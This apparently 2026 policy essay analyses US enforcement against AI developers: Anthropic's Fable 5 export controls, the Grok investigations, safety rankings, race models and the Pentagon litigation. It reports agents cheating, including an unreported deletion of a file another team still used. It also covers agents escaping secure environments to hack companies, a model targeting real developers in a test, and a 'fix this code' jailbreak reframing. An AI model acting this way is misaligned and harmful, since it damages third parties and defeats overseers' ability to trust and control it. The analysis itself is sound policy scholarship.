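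HPE had hired lobbyists close to the president. The department dismissed two senior antitrust officials in July, and one of them, Roger Alford, publicly accused colleagues of letting lobbyists' influence decide the case. The department denied this and defended the settlement on its merits. A group of Democratic state attorneys general joined the court's review to press for more information about the lobbying. Supporters of the deal said that intelligence officials wanted a stronger American competitor to China's Huawei. If that was the real reason, the leniency came from a national security judgment, which outsiders are as poorly placed to check as the evidence behind the June 2026 order.

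Democratic administrations have faced similar complaints. The Obama administration sued in 2013 to stop American Airlines from merging with US Airways, then settled within months. President Obama's former chief of staff, by then mayor of Chicago, had been lobbying the White House for the merger. A lawyer on the case told ProPublica that the staff were "almost entirely left out of the settlement decision", as quoted in The Sling, a website about competition policy.

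Outsiders learned about these cases because the government had already sued. If officials decide at the start to leave a company alone, there may be no withdrawn complaint or resignation to alert outsiders. A safety advocate can therefore count the AI developers that officials acted against, but not the ones they considered acting against and spared.

### Safety rankings and enforcement targets

One rough check is to compare government action with independent assessments of the developers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators that included tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced systems. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, nine days before the order against Anthropic. Anthropic came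 first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for preparing for systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Gray Swan, which sells security testing to AI developers, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how models behave, regardless of the policies their makers publish. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

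| Developer | Future of Life Institute grade and score | Cheating rate in Gray Swan's test | An example of government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 | The Pentagon's exclusion and the June export controls |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra | The request to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash | The antitrust case against Google over search, which had nothing to do with model safety |
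| xAI | F (0.65) | 50.9% for Grok 4.7 | Investigations of Grok in several countries |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | – | Italy's block on its chatbot in 2025, over privacy |

In June 2026, US officials held back models from the two companies with the best safety grades. The index grades companies' practices, but the danger a company poses also depends on what its models can do. Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working attacks for them without human help. Mistral came last in the index, but its models were well behind the leaders in capability. An official with no political motive, choosing by cyber capability, could easily have started with Anthropic and gone on to OpenAI.

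The Pentagon's action is harder to defend on these grounds, because the limits on military use that made Anthropic a target were a precaution. If officials select companies for taking such precautions, they are targeting the less risky ones, at least on the disputed issue. The index's reviewers did criticize Anthropic on this subject, though, citing its "questionable military engagements" and recommending stronger safeguards for military use.

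Neither ranking is strong evidence of which companies deserved enforcement. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public documents and a survey, and it acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Four companies, including xAI, didn't return the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safety controls. A reader who gives more weight to open access, or less to extreme risk, could reasonably rank the companies differently.

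Gray Swan's results don't rank companies clearly either. Google's models cheated in 8.0% to 62.8% of runs, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times the rate of its successor. The margins of error are wide, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another test, which measures whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack an agent. The cheating test also came months after the government's actions and covered newer models than the ones officials restricted. The complaint in June wasn't about cheating. Gray Swan's jailbreak tests are closer to that complaint, and in them a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

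Companies with good grades still had serious incidents. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its own capability evaluations in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A low cheating rate in one set of scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a developer's systems will behave well elsewhere.

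The index also covers only five American developers. If US officials had picked two at random, they would have had a one in ten chance of picking the two with the best grades. That chance is too high to support a theory about officials' motives, even before considering that the same two companies had some of the most capable models.

### The Grok investigations

The main example of governments pursuing a developer with poor safety grades involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X found that Grok would digitally undress people in photographs, including children, and post the results in public. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened formal investigations of X, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI. In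 February French police searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider criminal inquiry that had begun a year earlier.

Officials with very different politics went after the same product within a few weeks, so the product's behaviour is the most likely explanation. Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, and they had no obvious part in Musk's public quarrels with several European leaders. Musk accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship, and X called the French search political. Their suspicion isn't absurd, given those quarrels and the fact that California's attorney general is an elected Democrat. Some of the officials may have enjoyed acting against Musk, but they would probably have acted against a friendlier owner too.

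Whether regulators singled Grok out depends on what it is compared with. People had used other companies' image tools to make similar pictures, but Grok answered requests in public on a huge social network, where the person in the photograph and everyone else could see the result. This added to the harm, and a regulator could have announced it beforehand as a reason for acting against Grok first.

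In January, while other governments were opening their investigations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. Less than two months later, he moved to exclude Anthropic. The contrast makes it hard to believe that concern about unsafe developers was guiding the department, although a military buyer also has reasons for choosing a supplier that are unrelated to a safety index.

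The other governments did not clearly single out the developer that the rankings marked as riskiest. In the institute's previous index, from the winter before the scandal became public, xAI had a D and ranked fourth of eight. It fell to seventh of nine only in the summer edition, which added an indicator for major safety incidents and the company's response to them. The scandal that set off the investigations may therefore have helped lower the grade, along with xAI's failure to return the survey.

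The governments' investigations were also narrow. They covered sexual images and the protection of children and personal data, which are serious matters but have little to do with whether Grok could help someone attack a power grid. Regulators with different politics could agree about Grok because anyone with a phone could see what it had done. When a developer has poor protection against cyber misuse, there may be no such visible evidence, and regulators' choice of target then depends more on tips, private tests and whom they trust.

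## How much risk falls when one company is stopped

Stopping a dangerous developer prevents only the harm that people can't do just as easily with somebody else's model. The benefit also depends on how long the model is gone, what the developer fixes in the meantime and who loses a useful tool. The net harm that an action avoids is roughly

*h* × *t* × (1 − *s*) + *F* − *D* − *R*

Here *h* is the extra harm that people would do each week with the model's help, *t* is the number of weeks it is off the market, and *s* is the share of that harm that happens anyway because people switch to comparable models (substitution). *F* is the lasting gain from any fixes, and *D* is the value of the defensive uses that people lose. *R* is the harm from changing who leads the race to build more capable AI, and it is negative if the change makes the race safer.

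The same order to withdraw a model can be mildly harmful or very useful, depending on what else people can get. In an invented example, a model would add 10 units of harm a week, and officials withdraw it for 2.7 weeks, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, so 27 units are at stake. If substitutes would cause 90% of that harm anyway, the withdrawal avoids 2.7 units. If they would cause only 20%, it avoids 21.6. Adding 3 units for fixes and subtracting 8 for lost defensive uses brings the net benefit to −2.3 in the first case and 16.6 in the second, before counting effects on the race.

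The share *s* refers to harm, not customers. Most of Fable's ordinary users could switch to another model the same evening, but an attacker may have fewer choices. Substitution can also exceed 100%. Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days so its staff can detect attacks, and a hacker who moves to a model he can download and run himself escapes that monitoring. At 120% substitution, the withdrawal in the example would add 5.4 units of harm.

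### What attackers could use instead

How easily an attacker could replace Fable depended on how much of its capability they could unlock. While its safeguards held, Fable passed hacking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The method in Amazon's report unlocked a little more. A universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of tasks, would have unlocked capability close to that of Mythos 5, because Fable and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model.

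Anthropic showed Amazon's findings to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

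Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do that too, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Moussouris also thought other capable models could do what the report described. So substitution was probably close to 100% for this method.

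If someone had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, the relevant comparison would have been between GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5. Nobody had found one by the time Fable returned, but Anthropic disclosed at the launch that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

The figures people cited in June, 71% for GPT-5.5 and 69% for Mythos on expert tasks, don't quite make that comparison, because the Mythos model tested was Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had been giving to selected organisations since April. AISI also runs longer tests on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours, and "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. The results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI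 cyber capability advancing?*, which covers a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Test | Mythos Preview in April | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, completed attempts | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The April version of Mythos Preview looks about level with GPT-5.5. The newer version looks better, but with only ten attempts, chance alone would give Mythos a lead at least this big nearly one time in five if the two models were equally good at The Last Ones. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a gap, because only Mythos had finished it. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so a fully unlocked Fable would probably have been more useful to an attacker than GPT-5.5, at least for long attacks. It is hard to say how much more useful, because the simulated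 networks had no defenders and AISI gave the models a foothold inside.

Substitution also tends to increase over time. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier assumed that other frontier models were no more than a few months behind and that open-source models were less than a year behind. He added that people had already got similar results from cheaper models by improving the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work. In his view, a ban causes a short delay, which helps only if people use the time.

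The June order ended before most of that catching up could happen, so its benefit was limited mainly by the models already on sale and by how short it was. Sobhan reported that officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which slowed the catching up a little. Without that request, a new substitute would have arrived while Fable was still off the market. Each further company that officials restrict makes the first restriction more effective, which gives a safety advocate who dislikes selective enforcement a reason to want it extended to other companies.

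In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If "months" meant six, delaying every company's models by 2.7 weeks would have given defenders about a tenth more time to prepare, but the delay held back only one company's models.

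By December 2026, Fable 5 was well short of the most capable AI that attackers might get. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and AISI (2026) found in September that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks corrupt software that other people rely on. Within about three months of the June order, a second company had a dangerous model of this class, much as Schneier expected.

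### What defenders lost

Two days after the order, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, and other security leaders wrote to ask Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls. The letter had over 40 signatories that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they also argued Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

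Those two complaints are in tension. If an attacker can easily replace Fable with GPT-5.5, so can a defender, in which case the order did little good or harm.

The signatories have a partial answer, because the order covered two models with different users. Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, with its cyber safeguards lifted. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn the demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, and that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and tell it to find every bug. Ordinary criminals had no access to Mythos 5, so withdrawing it mainly took the strongest tool away from defenders. The exception would be any partner that officials rightly suspected of Chinese ties. But Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so some partners may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview.

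In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, reports that early access to Mythos Preview helped the Firefox team fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had told open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, of which 97 had patches. Krikorian concludes that the world is short of people to sort and repair flaws. He means this as an argument for keeping the models available, but it also suggests that the June order harmed defenders less than the signatories feared. With some 1,500 known flaws still unpatched, finding the next batch three weeks late makes little difference, unless the defenders were also relying on Mythos to write the repairs.

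The number of signatures on the letter should count for less than it seems to in judging the danger. Moussouris, who signed it, noted that the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's report. They were good judges of how useful the models were to defenders, but they relied on other people's descriptions of what Amazon's method had unlocked.

### What the new safeguards were worth

Anthropic trained the classifier that allowed Fable to go back on sale. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and began setting up a team to monitor the most important reporting channels around the clock.

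The value of the classifier depends on whether the behaviour it blocks was dangerous, and Anthropic didn't think it was. It had set Fable's original filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would not reach anything harmful, and it judged that Amazon's method unlocked only requests within this margin. If that is right, *F* is close to zero for the classifier, and the more frequent refusals of ordinary programming requests are a continuing drawback. If officials were right that the method gave attackers a useful starting point, *F* is larger, but they have published nothing that would let outsiders estimate *F*.

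The continuing harm can easily outweigh the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the extra refusals do defenders half a unit of harm a week for six months. The total is 13 units, nearly five times what the withdrawal avoided at 90% substitution. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Moussouris argued that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, because defenders also need to find and fix bugs. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to reduce false alarms, so the harm may have been temporary.

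The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others is a better candidate for a lasting gain. It scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. A jailbreak scores low on the first if weaker, widely available models can do the same thing, so the scale accounts for substitution. Officials using it on 12 June would have had to consider what GPT-5.5 could already do before they acted. Developers hadn't agreed on such a scale before the order, though they might have done so without it.

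### Slowing the company in front

Enforcement against a leading developer can also change how carefully the others build their next models. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race among several teams. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1 (not the substitution share above). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

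Suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. This lets the leader keep its safety as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead allows more caution.

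Here is how enforcement affects two developers in this model if their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 and their enmity is 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Capabilities afterwards | Lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Slow the leader by 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Slow the leader by 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
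| Slow the leader by 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Slow the second developer by 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Slow both by 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

Slowing the leader by 0.4 is the worst policy on the list because it brings the two developers level, but even slowing it by 0.2 triples the chance of disaster. Slowing the leader enough to give the rival a long lead doesn't raise the risk here, though it would if a third developer were close behind the rival. Slowing the rival instead lowers the risk.

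These results depend on teams knowing each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own, the winner's safety depends on its capability and not on its lead. If nobody knows any team's capability, all the teams choose the same level of safety, and a setback that nobody can see changes nothing. AI developers publish a good deal about their models, so the first assumption is probably closest to the real race. But the model puts all the danger in what the winner does at the finish, which leaves out criminals who misuse products before then. It also gives every team the same preferences, so a setback can't move the lead from a naturally careful team to a careless one.

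*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that choose how fast to develop. A disaster becomes more likely as the more capable firm's technology gets further ahead of a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. Stopping the leader gives safety research time to catch up until the rival reaches the level at which the leader stopped. The time gained is therefore at most the rival's lag, which could be a month or a day. A safety advocate who worries most about the absolute level of capability can favour slowing the leader, while one who worries about a close race has reason to oppose it.

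But officials get this benefit only if they stop development. Lutnick's June order stopped Anthropic from selling a model, but not from training the next one. The order did keep foreign employees from using the models in research until 26 June. Ball, whom Zvi quotes, suggested that this made it, by accident, "the first regulation on recursive self-improvement", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The effect was probably small. If Mythos 5 made the whole company's research one and a half times as fast as it was with the next best model, two weeks without it would have put Anthropic about five days behind, which would matter only in a very close race.

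An experiment gives some support to the idea that a setback makes developers less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people in a game where a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead.

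This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers had planned to test whether higher risk or players' attitudes to risk changed the players' choices. They found no support for either and looked at race position afterwards. The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players responded more reliably to whether their opponent had just made an unsafe move. They also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer can endanger everyone.

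### Whether Anthropic is the careful one

Many safety advocates disliked the order because they hope a careful developer will reach very powerful AI with enough of a lead to slow down and make it safe. If Anthropic is that developer, officials reduced its lead and punished it for publicising the dangers of its own models.

Anthropic's conduct, as well as its first place in the Future of Life Institute's index, is evidence of its care. In the month before Fable's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It accepted filters so broad that security professionals mocked them. It also kept Mythos from general release for months when it could have sold it.

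Some of Anthropic's conduct also gives reason for doubt. It said that releasing Fable safely "as soon as we could" was a priority, and went ahead even though AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. A company that put safety well ahead of sales might have given AISI a few more weeks. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable at launch also secretly performed worse when users asked for help building highly capable AI. Anthropic later changed this. A company that degrades its product without telling customers is harder to trust about other things, though an advocate might like the idea of slowing other people's AI research.

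In July, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Mythos 5 targeted real software developers. AISI had given it internet access, and the model had none of Fable's safety classifiers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one developer refused the malicious code the model submitted and that AISI found no resulting harm. AISI compared the incident to one that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had disclosed a week earlier. The gap between the two companies therefore looks smaller than it would if Anthropic were careful and its competitors careless, though Anthropic doesn't look worse than OpenAI.

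Anthropic is probably somewhat more careful than most of its competitors, but not by enough to settle whether slowing it is bad. In the race model, the leader is cautious because it is ahead, so any company in front would be somewhat cautious. An advocate who relies on Anthropic's character has to believe it would stay careful with a rival close behind, and the speed of Fable's release is some evidence that it wouldn't.

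### Stopping first and testing later

The government's best defence is that officials had to decide before most of this evidence existed. They reasoned that if American researchers could get round Fable's safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. A second researcher had claimed a jailbreak. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models could cause serious damage without safeguards and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Wrongly withdrawing the model was also the safer error, because officials could put it back on sale but couldn't undo an attack on a power grid.

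Stopping the model can be justified even if officials thought a disaster unlikely. Suppose withdrawing it would lose 20 units a week of defence and other useful work. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that attackers will soon unlock the full model and do 1,000 units of harm a week that they couldn't do with anything else. The expected harm from leaving the model up is then 50 units a week, so officials should stop it. If testing then cuts the probability to 1%, the expected harm falls to 10 units and they should let the model return. The break-even point is 2%, and nobody on 12 June could have distinguished 1% from 5% with much confidence.

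This is a good argument for a pause of several days. It supports a longer pause only while the tests keep producing worrying results. The two sides give conflicting accounts of the government's tests, so it is unclear whether those tests did.

The argument also applies only to Fable. A jailbreak of that model is no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations that already had it without the cyber safeguards. Officials needed a separate reason for that, such as their suspicions about Chinese access, and a narrower order against the suspect partner would have addressed those suspicions.

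This defence is hardest to reconcile with how officials treated GPT-5.5. Anyone could use the model, it had completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, and Moussouris thought that Fable's American rivals had weaker guardrails. If officials believed in stopping first under uncertainty, they had some reason to ask OpenAI for a pause that same weekend, or at least to test GPT-5.5 against the same report. They limited its successor two weeks later but left GPT-5.5 on sale.

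## How courts judge official motive

Anthropic negotiated its way out of the June order, but it sued over the Pentagon's decision to exclude it. By late September, two federal courts had ruled on that dispute and disagreed about why officials had excluded the company.

No general rule of American law forbids officials to enforce a valid law for a bad reason, so a company that objects to their motive has to bring a narrower claim, such as retaliation, selective enforcement or pretext. Courts do catch some bad motives, mostly when officials state them openly. Because courts don't catch them reliably, safety advocates can't leave the fairness of an action to the company's lawyers and ask only whether it reduced the danger.

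### What a company has to prove

The First Amendment forbids retaliation, meaning official punishment for protected speech. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two cases, sets out the test in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company must show that the Constitution protected its speech and that the official response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", or make an ordinary person hesitate to speak again. It must also show that the speech was a substantial motive for the response, though not necessarily the only one.

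If the company shows all this, the burden shifts to the government, which must prove that it would have acted the same way if the company had kept quiet. It isn't enough to prove that it lawfully could have. Suppose a fire inspector visits a nightclub the day after its owner criticised the mayor. The city should win if the club was already on that day's inspection list, but would probably lose if the mayor's office asked for the visit.

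The government has a stronger defense when its target really broke the law, but it can still lose. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Supreme Court required people who sue over a retaliatory prosecution to show that prosecutors lacked probable cause. But in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it let the gun-rights group's claim go ahead even though the group had endorsed insurance policies that broke state law. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had been investigating those policies. The group alleged that she told Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, that she would go easy on other breaches if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion, and *Vullo* is now the leading modern precedent on informal requests backed by a threat. In 2025, however, an appeals court ruled that the group couldn't collect damages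 from Vullo because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted in 2018.

A claim of selective enforcement needs a comparator as well as a forbidden motive. A comparator is someone in a similar position against whom the law wasn't enforced. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles asked to see the prosecutors' files. They showed that the defendant was black in all 24 similar cases their lawyers' office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court refused, because they hadn't identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged and didn't. This requirement is hard to meet, because defendants must produce some evidence of a comparator before they can see the files most likely to reveal one.

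This rule is especially hard on a frontier developer. A speeding driver can point to thousands of other speeding drivers, but Anthropic has only a handful of competitors, each with different models and safeguards. The government can therefore nearly always find a difference that it says matters.

A company that claims pretext doesn't have to show that a similar company was treated better, or that it was punished for protected speech. It relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency decisions that officials haven't properly reasoned. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had decided to add the question before looking for a department to request it.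 The Supreme Court called his explanation contrived and sent the decision back, by five votes to four.

But the Court also held that Ross had the legal power to ask the question, and that judges can't overturn a policy just because politics influenced it. He could have tried again with an honest reason if there had been time before the forms had to be printed. So a company that proves pretext may win only a short delay and a better explanation.

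### From a contract clause to two designations

Lin treats most of the facts in the Pentagon case as undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it added an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do things ordinary customers couldn't, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the military did with Claude and had no technical way to enforce those terms.

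In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, under a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed each other draft wording. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

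Both sides also argued in public. On 9 January Hegseth issued a memorandum that dismissed "Utopian Idealism" and ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. That month Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he gave the *New York Times* an interview about it.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 pm that Friday to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the military is unlikely to need a model that is too dangerous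 for it to use.

Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. On Friday afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post. He directed his department to make the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, whether or not it was related to defence. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

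Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk assessment afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. Anthropic received the notice on Wednesday. Michael had emailed Amodei that same morning about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had relied on two laws with similar wording, which sent the dispute to two courts.

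| | The Pentagon's own statute | The government-wide statute of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where the company sues | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
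| Result | Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August | The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin suspended the designation before her and the orders in the two posts. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

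### Why Lin found retaliation

The government told Lin that a contract negotiation involves no speech. She disagreed, partly because the Supreme Court had said in *Vullo* that officials can suppress speech by attacking an organisation's business relationships. The government didn't contest that its actions would chill speech. The remaining issue was motive, and most of the evidence for it came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in a post. Even Michael's risk assessment said the danger had grown as Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

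The burden then shifted to the government, which argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin wasn't persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company and cleared it for secret work. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

The government's best evidence on this point is Hegseth's ultimatum. He tied the designation to the contract clause two days before Amodei publicly refused, and Anthropic could presumably have avoided the designation by signing. Lin answers that government lawyers later said they feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, so signing wouldn't have removed the supposed risk. That makes the lawyers' argument hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, but it doesn't show that Hegseth would have punished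 a company that gave in.

Still, the test concerns a company that refuses quietly, and the ordinary response to such a supplier is to buy from someone else. Hegseth said at the meeting that he had many other vendors. The government had to prove that he would have gone much further than switching vendors even if the company had refused quietly, and its record didn't show that. Lin's finding is most secure for the ban on contractors' unrelated business, because the government conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

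Lin also found that the Pentagon's reasons looked pretextual, and she compared them with Ross's. Hegseth had announced the conclusion before Michael wrote the justification, which then changed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access a model once the military is running it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. Government lawyers dropped the warning and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. They also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei attacked the Pentagon's honesty, but the press published it the day after Hegseth signed.

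The Pentagon had skipped steps that might have slowed it down. The statute required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six letters discussed none. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead.

Lin acknowledged the government has more freedom when it acts as a customer. Courts let agencies weigh their own efficiency against a contractor's right to speak, much as an employer might. But she thought officials had gone far beyond choosing a supplier by trying to cut Anthropic off from other companies and make an example of it. She did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

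### Why the appeals court disagreed

Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. They found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A recent dispute about a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would follow instructions.

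Lin had considered the same incidents and given them little weight. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The record didn't show what the executive had asked, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

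Part of the disagreement comes from the statutes' wording. An American contractor that insists on a contract term is hard to call "an adversary", but it is certainly "any person". The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without ill intent. On this reading, the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA had backed Anthropic in court, but it quotes both sides of the panel.

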